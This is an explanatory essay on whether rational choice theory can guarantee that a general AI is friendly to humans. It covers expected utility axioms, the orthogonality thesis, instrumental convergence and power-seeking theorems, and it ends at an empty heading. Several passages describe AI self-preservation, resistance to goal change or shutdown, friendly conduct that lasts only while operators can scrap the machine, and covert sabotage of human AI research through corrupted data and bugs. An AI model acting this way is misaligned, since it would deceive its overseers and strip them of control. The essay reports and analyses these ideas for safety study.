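# Can rational choice theory guarantee that a general AI would be friendly to humans?

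## What rational choice theory says, and what "friendly" means

Rational choice theory is a theory of how an agent should choose. An agent is rational if its choices fit its beliefs and its consistent preferences. Economists use the theory to model shoppers, firms and voters, and AI researchers have borrowed it as a pattern for the machines they want to build. The computer scientists Parkes and Wellman, quoted in Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), describe their field's aim as "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. A general AI is one that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. Some people hope that a general AI built on this pattern would treat humans well simply because it was rational. Critics answer that the theory covers how an agent pursues its goals but not what those goals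 are.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, explain why the answer matters. Luke Muehlhauser then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They expect machines to surpass humans in general reasoning, as they already have in arithmetic and chess, and perhaps suddenly, once AIs can improve their own design. Humans might then be as unable to negotiate with the machines as chimpanzees are with humans. Even a machine with a goal as harmless as solving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, would have a use for the resources that people live on. Muehlhauser and Bostrom hope that the people who design these machines can make human welfare one of the machines' goals. They do not expect a machine to acquire that goal just by being intelligent, since it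 can search for effective plans to achieve any goal. Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis.

### Preferences and the four axioms

An agent's preferences are its ranking of outcomes. Given a choice between two outcomes, it takes the one it ranks higher. Most real choices are uncertain, so the theory describes the options as what economists call lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A job offer and a factory's production plan are both lotteries.

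Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose among lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". A utility function u puts a number on every outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, with each weighted by its probability:

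EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738, to explain why nobody would pay a fortune for a coin-tossing gamble whose average prize is infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it a new foundation in 1944. Their main contribution, according to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, was to derive the formula from axioms about an agent's preferences over lotteries. In plain words, the axioms are these:

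- Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity. If the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, it ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then there is some probability, above 0 and below 1, at which it is indifferent between having M for certain and taking a gamble that yields L with that probability and N otherwise.
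- Independence. The agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", whatever N is and for any p above 0. Mixing the same third possibility into both options does not change their order. Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms* has a version of this one under the names "substitution" and "sure-thing principle".

A common defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose out by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to swap its drink for one it prefers. Three swaps will leave it with the drink it started with and three cents less. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report the more general argument that agents who break such axioms have weaknesses that other agents can exploit, so a capable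 AI would have reason to modify itself to satisfy the axioms.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. To sketch the proof, suppose the agent has a best outcome and a worst one, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. By continuity, each outcome x in between has a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing how the agent ranks the lottery. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the total chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the formula above.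 Independence also implies that the agent prefers whichever of two such gambles has the higher chance of the best outcome, so it ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

The theorem shows that an agent that satisfies the axioms chooses *as if* it were maximizing expected utility, though it need not calculate anything. The utility numbers only represent the agent's choices, and doubling them all or adding 50 to each would not change any decision. They don't measure pleasure or moral worth. *Expected utility* (2002) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that their scale had any normative significance. AI researchers use close relatives of the utility function under other names, and Naudé lists reward functions, objective functions and loss functions among them.

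Philosophers have not settled whether expected utility theory captures all of rational preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All four concern the form that preferences may take, not what an agent ought to want. Real agents may not fit the theory at all. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), humans do not have a single utility function, and large language models' answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values. If that is right, it weakens predictions of disaster that start from a machine with one overriding goal. But it does not help rational choice theory guarantee good behaviour, because such a guarantee could cover only the agents that the theory describes.

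### Two plans for a paperclip factory

An example shows how much an AI's choice depends on its utility function. An AI runs a paperclip factory and must choose between two plans, knowing the output and risk of each. Plan A makes 100 paperclips and carries a 10% chance of serious harm to people. Plan B makes 60 paperclips and harms nobody.

Suppose first that the AI's utility function counts only paperclips. Plan A then has an expected utility of 100 and plan B has 60, so the AI picks A. It has the correct probability of harm but gives the harm zero weight.

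Suppose the utility function also subtracts 1,000 if people come to serious harm. Plan A has a 90% chance of a result worth 100 and a 10% chance of a result worth −900, which averages to 0. Plan B is still worth 60, so the AI picks B. Both AIs hold the same beliefs and reason from them correctly, so decision theory counts them as equally rational. An AI that *added* 1,000 for the harm would value plan A at 200, and its reasoning would be just as sound.

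Caring about people to some extent is not enough, either. If h is the weight on harm, plan A is worth 100 − 0.1h, which falls below 60 only when h exceeds 400. An AI with a weight of 300 cares about avoiding harm to people but still chooses A, by 70 to 60.

The axioms also conflict with an absolute ban on harm. Suppose an AI prefers 100 harmless paperclips to 60, prefers 60 to any result with serious harm, and would never accept any chance of harm to get more paperclips. Continuity requires some probability of harm at which the AI would be indifferent between the safe 60 and a gamble between the harmless 100 and serious harm, but for this AI no such probability exists. An engineer could come close to a ban by making h enormous, but an agent that meets the axioms would still accept a small enough chance of harm to get more paperclips.

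Neither the AI that picks A nor the AI that picks B is selfish in the everyday sense. The one that counts only paperclips places no value on its own comfort, and it wants to survive only so far as its survival leads to more paperclips. It would favour melting down its own hardware if that raised the total. A charity worker whose utility function counts only the welfare of strangers can satisfy the same four axioms. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length work on designing a benevolent machine, has a section titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", meaning that a machine that did not evolve need not be selfish.

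A final goal is something that an agent wants for its own sake. An AI's self-interest here means whatever advances its final goals, even if those goals have nothing to do with the AI itself. A self-interest argument therefore claims that friendly behaviour is the best way for an AI to get what it wants, whatever that is. A lack of ego, greed or malice would not guarantee that an AI is safe, because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, indifference to human values could be enough to make a powerful AI a threat to human existence.

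### Friendly goals and friendly conduct

Writers have used "friendly AI" in two senses. Under Yudkowsky's definition, an AI advanced enough to make real-world plans is friendly if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He added that the term implied no particular internal design, only behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that others use the phrase more narrowly, for designs in which benefiting humans is the overarching value and every other goal derives from it.

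Friendly goals are final goals that include the welfare of humans. Friendly conduct is behaviour that respects human interests, whatever the goals behind it. Either can occur without the other, as the factory example shows. If the operators of the AI that counts only paperclips would scrap it after any serious accident, it would lose 1,000 paperclips of future production. Plan A would then be worth 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 0, and the AI would pick plan B. The calculation is the same as for the AI that gives weight to the harm itself, so an observer who saw only the choice could not tell the two machines apart. But if the operators lost the power to scrap the machine, plan A would again be worth 100 to the AI that counts only paperclips, while it would still be worth 0 to the AI that gives weight to the harm.

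An AI with friendly goals can also act in unfriendly ways. The AI with a weight of 300 is one example. Another subtracts the full 1,000 for harm but wrongly believes that the chance of harm is 1%, so it values plan A at 90 and chooses it. Friendly conduct depends on the AI's beliefs and the strength of its competing goals, as well as on whether its utility function includes human welfare.

Deciding what goals a friendly AI should have is hard. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine that the ancient Greeks had built the first superintelligent machines and made their own values the machines' final goal. By present standards this would have been a tragedy, because those values permitted slavery, and people today have little reason to think that their own values are the end of moral progress. One proposal they mention is to have the machine work out what people would value if they knew more and were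 wiser. A much lower standard is enough to test whether rationality guarantees friendliness. Sotala and Yampolskiy appeal to values that nearly everyone shares, such as that an AI should not destroy humanity or forcibly reprogram people's brains. If a rational agent could violate even these, rationality would not guarantee friendliness, however disputes about the finer points of human value were settled.

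### What a guarantee would be

A guarantee that rational AI would be friendly has to hold for any utility function that fits the axioms, whatever the agent believes and whatever situation it meets. A single counterexample refutes it, and the AI that counts only paperclips and picks plan A is one. The axioms by themselves therefore guarantee neither friendly goals nor friendly conduct. A defender of self-interest arguments also needs facts about the world, such as the threat to scrap the machine, that make harming people work against an AI's goals, whatever those goals are.

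Once such facts are added, the claim is that rational agents will behave well *if* certain conditions hold. Thompson (2025) argues for claims of this kind with a simple economic model of a superintelligent AI that wants to acquire as much as it can. In one version, humans can flee from one such AI to its rivals, and this competition reduces how much each AI takes from them. The value of such a result depends on whether its conditions will hold and on how strong its conclusion is. Thompson concludes only that the AI refrains from "full predation", so it could still take a good deal from humans.

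Other claims concern likelihood. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, predicts that a superintelligence whose final goals were harmful to people would "usually" keep those goals, however good it was at moral judgement. A single exception would not refute this prediction, nor would one refute the claim that most AIs would turn out well. Evidence about the AIs that companies build bears directly on claims about likelihood, but it can only refute a guarantee, not establish one.

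A guarantee also differs from a good result. Much of this debate has taken place on the forum LessWrong. The discussion page for its wiki entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* records a 2009 disagreement over whether an AI counts as friendly because its effects are good or because its design made good effects very probable. The page describes an AI that first tosses a fair coin. On heads it destroys humanity, and on tails it works on an open problem in mathematics. If the coin landed tails, people would come to no harm and might even gain a theorem, but nobody would say they had been safe.

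### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, distinguish three ways greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well even if its makers did not give it friendly goals. The AI might have direct instrumental motives, treating people well because that serves its other goals, as with the AI that behaves well to avoid being scrapped. It might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, which would still influence its conduct when kindness does not serve its other goals. Or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake, and so end up with friendly goals. Fox and Shulman argue that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately provide for them.

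LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki entry that Fox helped to edit, gives the reasons. Humans cooperate for immediate returns, to protect their reputations, and because their societies reward cooperation and punish misbehaviour. Those motives depend on roughly equal power, and an AI far more intelligent than humans would have little to gain or fear from humans. Some humans also come to value benevolence for its own sake, a moral shift that the entry traces to Kant. A powerful AI would probably avoid such a shift, because changing its goals would generally make it less likely to achieve its current ones.

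In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* and in his talks, Fox argued against the claim that benevolence *follows* from intelligence. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, replied to a talk in which Fox had used the human treatment of horses to show how little the strong need to care about the weak. Cannon pointed to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. The movement does show concern for creatures that cannot punish or repay, but its members already had human sympathies to extend, and an AI might have none. Cannon also asked whether an AI that set out to cure cancer could count as superintelligent if it destroyed the context that gave the task its point. That objection may hold for goals that need living patients, but it does not hold for a goal such as making paperclips. Finally, he argued that natural minds, and even existing computer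 programs, have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context, so a machine with one fixed goal might not count as superintelligent. Such flexibility could move an AI's goals toward human welfare, but Cannon gave no reason why it must. He agreed with Fox that engineers should build benevolence into such a machine and not count on it to emerge.

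## Why consistent choice leaves an agent's goals open

The AI that counts only paperclips and picks plan A is one counterexample to the claim that rational agents are friendly. Critics of that claim also have a general argument:

1. Rational choice theory constrains only the pattern of an agent's preferences, through axioms such as transitivity.
2. Many patterns that satisfy the axioms give no weight to human welfare.
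3. In some situations, an agent with such preferences gets more of what it wants by harming people.
4. Rationality alone therefore does not guarantee that an agent will leave people unharmed.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. People who dispute it usually doubt that a highly intelligent machine could have the preferences in premise 2, or that it would be the kind of agent the axioms describe. Some critics go further than the argument and claim that the situations in premise 3 are the normal case.

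### From Hume to the orthogonality thesis

Premise 1 is older than the axioms. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He said the same of choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, so he was not claiming that selfishness is more reasonable than altruism. On his view, we use reason to learn what is true and which means lead to which ends, and a preference is unreasonable only if it rests on a mistake about one of these. So a man who knows exactly what the end of the world involves can prefer it to a scratch without being unreasonable.

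Unlike Hume, rational choice theory requires preferences to be consistent, but the man who prefers the end of the world to a scratch on his finger can meet that requirement. A utility of 0 for the scratch and 1 for the end of the world represents his preference, and any assignment of utilities to outcomes yields preferences that satisfy all four axioms.

Bostrom's (2012) orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligent machine might have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi forever.

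One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good, and that this belief would move it to act. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. But Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on Hume, and he describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire them. Or its makers might build something so alien that it has nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires, yet still steers the world toward a goal. Bostrom also chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers think that being fully rational takes more than skill with means and ends.

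In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, which he thinks is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent. A goal could also be so complicated that the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. Armstrong excludes such cases and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

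His main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI would work equally well for any goal that someone can measure and turn into a reward. No computer could run it, so Armstrong imagines giving an agent with AIXI's impossible resources the job of designing a machine that could exist and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. That machine would be the intelligent real-world agent the thesis needs. Someone who denies the thesis has to name a goal for which this fails, and claim that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build an efficient machine with that goal would never manage it. That claim is very hard to believe for a goal like making paperclips.

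However, the imagined designer might find that the most effective paperclip machine makes paperclips for some other reason, such as pay. Armstrong's informal definition of a goal mostly deals with this problem. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has making ice cream among its goals. This definition may be too loose for a theory of the mind, but it is enough for questions about behavior, since a machine that reliably turns everything into paperclips is dangerous whatever its reasons.

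Armstrong argues that *humans* could probably build an intelligent machine with any goal, though he does not claim to have proved it. The thesis is trivially true if engineers write the utility function as a separate part of the program, because they can replace it with another. Neural networks and human brains have no such part, so for these he relies on the variety of human motives, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He argues that if we could build human-like AIs at all, we could build one with any goal that some human has had.

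### The mixture result

The critics' argument relies on a central mathematical fact about expected utility. Suppose an agent has finitely many options, each a lottery over the same finite list of outcomes. An option is a *mixture* of the others if you could reproduce its probabilities by picking among the others at random with fixed odds. Then an option is uniquely best for some utility function exactly when it is not a mixture of the others.

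Half of this follows from the fact that a mixture's expected utility is the average of its ingredients' expected utilities, weighted by their odds. An average cannot exceed every number in it, so at least one ingredient is at least as good as the mixture, and the mixture cannot be uniquely best.

For the other half, each lottery can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for the probability of each outcome. The mixtures of the other options fill a solid shape with those options at its corners. If our option is not a mixture of the others, it lies outside the shape, and a theorem of geometry guarantees a flat boundary with the option strictly on one side and the whole shape on the other. The direction at right angles to the boundary gives a number for each outcome. With those numbers as utilities, our option has a higher expected utility than any of the others. The philosopher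 Christian Tarsney uses the same theorem in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

Three plans for a paperclip factory show how it works:

| Plan | Large batch, people hurt | Large batch, nobody hurt | Small batch, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fast | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 10% | 40% | 50% |

A large batch is 100 paperclips and a small one is 60. An AI that counts only paperclips values the careful plan at 60, the fast plan at 100 and the coin toss at 80, so it chooses the fast plan. An AI that also subtracts 1,000 if people are hurt values them at 60, −100 and −20, so it chooses the careful plan. Both AIs value the coin toss exactly halfway between the other two plans because it gives an equal chance of each. This is true for every utility function, so no expected-utility maximizer prefers the coin toss to both of the other plans.

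Now suppose the third plan is a little worse for people. It gives a 15% chance of a large batch with people hurt, a 35% chance of a large batch with nobody hurt, and a 50% chance of a small batch. This plan is not a mixture of the careful and fast plans, so by the theorem, some utility function makes it uniquely best. One such function assigns 10 to the large batch with injuries, 0 to the harmless large batch, and 2 to the small batch. The careful and fast plans are then both worth 2, and the third plan is worth 0.15 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. These preferences are strange and nasty, but they are consistent.

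So if a harmful option is not a mixture of the others, some rational agent prefers it to all of them. The exception for mixtures does not protect people, because a mixture's chance of harm is the average of the chances in the options it combines, so at least one of those options is as likely to hurt people as the mixture is. Removing every option that could hurt people would protect them, but that protection would come from the limited set of options and would work just as well with a badly motivated agent.

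### Possible goals and likely goals

The mixture result and the orthogonality thesis are both about what is possible. Neither implies that AI companies will build a machine that wants to hurt people or doesn't care about them. Even if most possible utility functions ignore humans, it doesn't follow that most AIs will, because engineers don't pick utility functions at random.

Bostrom himself thinks we could often predict a machine's goals. If its designers know how to give it a stable goal, we can expect the machine to pursue it. If they copy a human brain in software, the copy may inherit the human's motives, though the process could also corrupt them. He notes that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful in practice mainly as a warning to designers that intelligence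 alone will not give a machine good goals if they fail to.

To find out which goals are likely, we need evidence about training. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest took one key, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. When the researchers then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though it could use only half of them. It had learned a goal that matched the reward in training but not in the new world.

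This experiment shows that a training process can produce a goal its designers did not intend, but not that such a goal will be dangerous. Collecting spare keys is harmless, and a small AI in a simple game is weak evidence about what a general AI would want. Still, the result does count against the idea that an AI that learns to do a task well also learns the right goal.

### If advanced AIs do not maximize expected utility

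A real AI might not satisfy the axioms at all. The usual argument that it would, reported by Sotala and Yampolskiy, is that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, so a capable AI would remove the inconsistencies. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a problem with each step.

Nobody has shown that an agent who violates continuity can be led into a sure loss. The AI with an absolute ban on harm is one such agent. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of serious harm, and it would still pay a penny if the risk were 0.01% or a billion times smaller. These payments may be wasteful, but no series of trades is certain to leave the AI worse off.

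Even when a violation makes an agent exploitable, the agent may have no good reason to fix it. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, like the agent that paid to trade in a circle between tea, coffee and juice. Yet companies with such boards do well in fiercely competitive markets. Exploiting the board would require someone to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the things it wants to trade, and lying to the board is usually easier.

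Consistency also has drawbacks. For an agent with a detailed picture of the world, finding the option with the highest expected utility can take more computation than any machine could do. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. If the AI prefers C to A, but its successor can be made consistent only by preferring A to C, the successor will use resources to swap C for A, which the original AI regards as worse than useless. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation may move AIs only partway toward maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations they meet often.

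His last objection is that we could know an AI maximizes expected utility and still not know what it will do. We can call the agent that paid to swap its drinks in a circle irrational, or we can say it wants coffee at noon, tea at one o'clock and juice at two. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can always find a utility function that fits the agent's choices. Likewise, an agent that prefers the coin toss to both of the other factory plans would count as rational if we said it values the toss itself. The theory rules out the coin toss as a unique favourite only because we agreed on a list of three outcomes beforehand.

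Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, concentrate on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent cannot compare A with B, but prefers A to a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B, then swap B for the worse version of A, and end up worse off. Other philosophers have pointed out that the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can leave A and B unranked forever without losing out this way.

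Tan and colleagues think that some gaps of this sort would make AI safer. An assistant that earns reward in whatever context its user puts it in, and cares about the total, has a reason to manipulate the user into giving it easier tasks. If the assistant instead had complete preferences within each sequence of contexts but no preference between different sequences, it would do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it got. The idea extends the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work on agents that neither seek nor resist being shut down. Tan and colleagues admit that it's unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

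None of this supports a guarantee of friendliness, and most of it weakens the case for one. If we decide that rationality doesn't require continuity or completeness, we allow more kinds of agent and rule out none of the old ones, so an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips is still rational. Dropping continuity allows an AI that would never accept any chance of harming people, but also one that would accept any amount of harm for a tiny chance of one more paperclip. The safe gaps in preferences that Tan and colleagues propose would be a choice by designers, who could equally well build a machine without them.

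A machine that only approximately maximizes paperclips would still choose plan A, because choosing between 100 paperclips and 60 takes almost no computation. The counterexample therefore doesn't need a perfect paperclip maximizer, which might be impossible because it would need too much computation.

### Do most goals lead to conflict with humans?

The critics' argument so far requires only that an agent gains by harming people in some situations. A stronger claim is that nearly any ambitious goal gives an agent reasons to act against us. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea but disliked the word "drive", pointing out that most people have an instrumental reason to file their tax returns but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

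Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that some things increase an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- Survival. An agent that still exists next year can work toward its goal next year.
- Keeping its present goals. A machine that wants paperclips now will get fewer of them if someone changes it to want staples.
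- Better thinking, which leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, which gets more out of the same materials.
- More resources, which are useful for almost anything, including making sure of what the agent already has.

The last of these applies even to goals that sound modest. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to recount them, and then to check the recount. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI still has a reason to continue if it has nothing better to do and using the resources has no downside for it.

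Bostrom notes limits to these claims. An agent with a reliable adviser may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain once it settles on a rock. An agent that arrives after its rivals have claimed all the resources may gain nothing by expanding. In some situations, promoting human welfare could even be the best way for a machine to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom warns against relying on this, because the machine would turn on people as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them.

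#### The power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to turn this into mathematics. The best-known results, from Turner and colleagues (2021), are based on a counting argument. Suppose an AI can let its operators shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals except that it has a favourite among the four. For any utility function that puts shutdown first, swapping the utility of shutdown with that of each other outcome in turn gives three utility functions that put staying on first. If we have no reason to think any of these four functions more likely than the others, the chance that the AI prefers to stay on is 3 in 4.

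Turner and colleagues used a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states, collects rewards and discounts later ones. Tarsney thinks this model assumes too much about the agent's goals, so he looks for results that hold for any expected-utility maximizer facing a finite series of choices and chance events. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. He imagines drawing the agent's utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

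Such an agent is more likely to take one path than another if the first offers every lottery the second does and at least one more. It might still take the second, since it may have no use for the extra lottery. Survival is roughly a case of this, because a living agent can either do nothing, as a dead one must, or do something else. If the extra lotteries expand the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to take the path that offers them, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

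Real choices rarely look like that. They usually close off some possibilities and open others, so the agent's behaviour depends on what it wants. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent faces four possible outcomes and can take one of two paths. On the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. Which path gives it more power?

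Suppose the agent is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three of the outcomes and 0 for the fourth. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising the probability of a good one gives 5/6. Now suppose it is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest. Ruling out one of the others gives it 1/3, while raising the probability of its favourite gives 1/2. Without some idea of which kind of agent we have, we cannot say which path it is more likely to take. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still reliably predict what a random agent will tend to choose.

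He thinks the prediction is more useful for an AI with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. Nearly every expected-utility maximizer would have reason to seek such power, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required great sacrifices. He expects the theory to predict much less in a world of many powerful agents, where none has a realistic chance of anything like absolute power.

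#### The critics of convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had already argued in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the case was weaker than its supporters believed. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes him, randomly selected desires create only biases toward certain choices, not guarantees. Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most ends but does not think that seeking power is one of them. He also warns against defining "power" as just the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, since that makes it true by definition that everyone has a reason to want it. Tarsney replies that his own definitions do not mention the agent's ends, and that we can learn something even from simple results about what an agent would risk for more options.

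*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 paper on the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe, objects that even if power is useful for nearly any goal, we do not know how much of it an agent would pursue, or how much it would harm others in the process. Many people want more money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over all of humanity. Fear of failure only partly explains this, since most people don't find world domination appealing.

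This is a good reply to someone who infers directly from "power is useful" that "AI will take over", but it is less reassuring about a machine that lacks ordinary human motives. People who find world domination unappealing have things they care about more, such as friends and a quiet life, and many also care about the people they would have to dominate. A machine with none of these motives would need some other reason not to seek domination.

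One agent's power also need not come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. If an AI did not care about human welfare, its plans would probably clash with ours at some point, but how often and how seriously would depend on its goals and its environment.

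Another problem with all these results is that they assume random utility functions, which real AIs will not have. Tarsney says that he has not argued otherwise, and he leaves open that future AIs may have goals that make them averse to seeking power. The theorems show at most what to expect if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. That is enough to reject the assumption that an AI with harmless-sounding goals must be harmless, but it falls far short of showing that conflict is likely with the AIs companies actually build.

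### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Self-improvement is a good test of instrumental convergence because it makes two of the reasons on Bostrom's list conflict. A more intelligent AI would be better at achieving its goals, but an improved version might have different goals. Salib thinks this risk would usually stop an AI from improving itself. He argues that if humans have reason to fear a machine smarter than themselves, so does an AI considering building one.

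If an AI cares only about the paperclips it makes itself, a more capable successor with exactly the same goal would be a competitor, because the successor would care only about *its* own paperclips. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because it is easier to train a machine by rewarding it for what it does than by rewarding it whenever anyone makes a paperclip.

The first AI could try to tie itself and its successor to the same reward, so that they succeed or fail together. But like the AI that collected useless keys, it may have learned to value something other than what its makers rewarded, such as bending metal into paperclip shapes. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The makers would consider this progress, but by the first AI's standard, a powerful machine would be wasting the world's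 metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among billions of numerical parameters and copy them, which is as hard for it as reading an AI's goals is for us.

Whether an AI holds off on improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. He thinks seeing the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and keeping the goals fixed is hardest. In that case, an AI would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would then wait until it knew how to keep its goals fixed. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the choice were left to the AIs. If keeping goals fixed turned out to be easier than improving AI, AIs would not need to wait,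 but then humans, who can already improve AI, should soon be able to solve the problem too.

Salib assumes that abilities emerge roughly in order of difficulty, and his argument doesn't rule out every kind of self-improvement. An AI might run on faster hardware without retraining, though he thinks even this could change its priorities. More importantly, the risk of losing its goals gives an AI a reason not to improve itself, but the expected gains may outweigh that risk. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, and expects 1,000 if it stays as it is. An upgraded version would make 50,000 if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. Upgrading yields more paperclips in expectation if the chance of keeping the goal is above 2%. Bostrom similarly says that an AI with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence would place a very high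 value on improving its own mind.

If Salib is right, one common story about how AI becomes dangerous is less likely than many people have assumed. But the AIs he describes would avoid building better AIs in order to protect their own goals, and they would have the same reason to stop humans from building them. He suggests they might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code and damage their hardware. He points out that this could save humanity from building a superintelligence that destroys it. It would also mean that machines were secretly sabotaging human research.

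## Whether a fuller account of reason would supply friendly goals

Rational choice theory requires only that an agent's preferences fit together, but some philosophers think reason requires more. Hume thought that reason only finds the means to whatever an agent wants. Immanuel Kant thought that it also applies to the ends themselves, so a fully rational agent would be moral. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that if Kant was right, and if more intelligent machines are also more rational in Kant's sense, then machines would become more moral as they became more intelligent. Chalmers leaned toward Hume's view but wasn't certain. He also noted that Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, in which case a machine could be extremely intelligent and still lack that rationality.

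A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) gives reasons to side with Hume. Possible artificial minds are far more varied than human ones. Superintelligence might develop from a program for fighting wars, exploiting stock markets or keeping lonely people company, and it would be odd if such different machines all ended up with the same goals. Even if rational agents converge on goals, the post adds, this may be true only of those with conscious goals, plans and values. A short-sighted machine might fall outside that group and still be very good at manipulating its surroundings.

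### Preferences that look irrational in themselves

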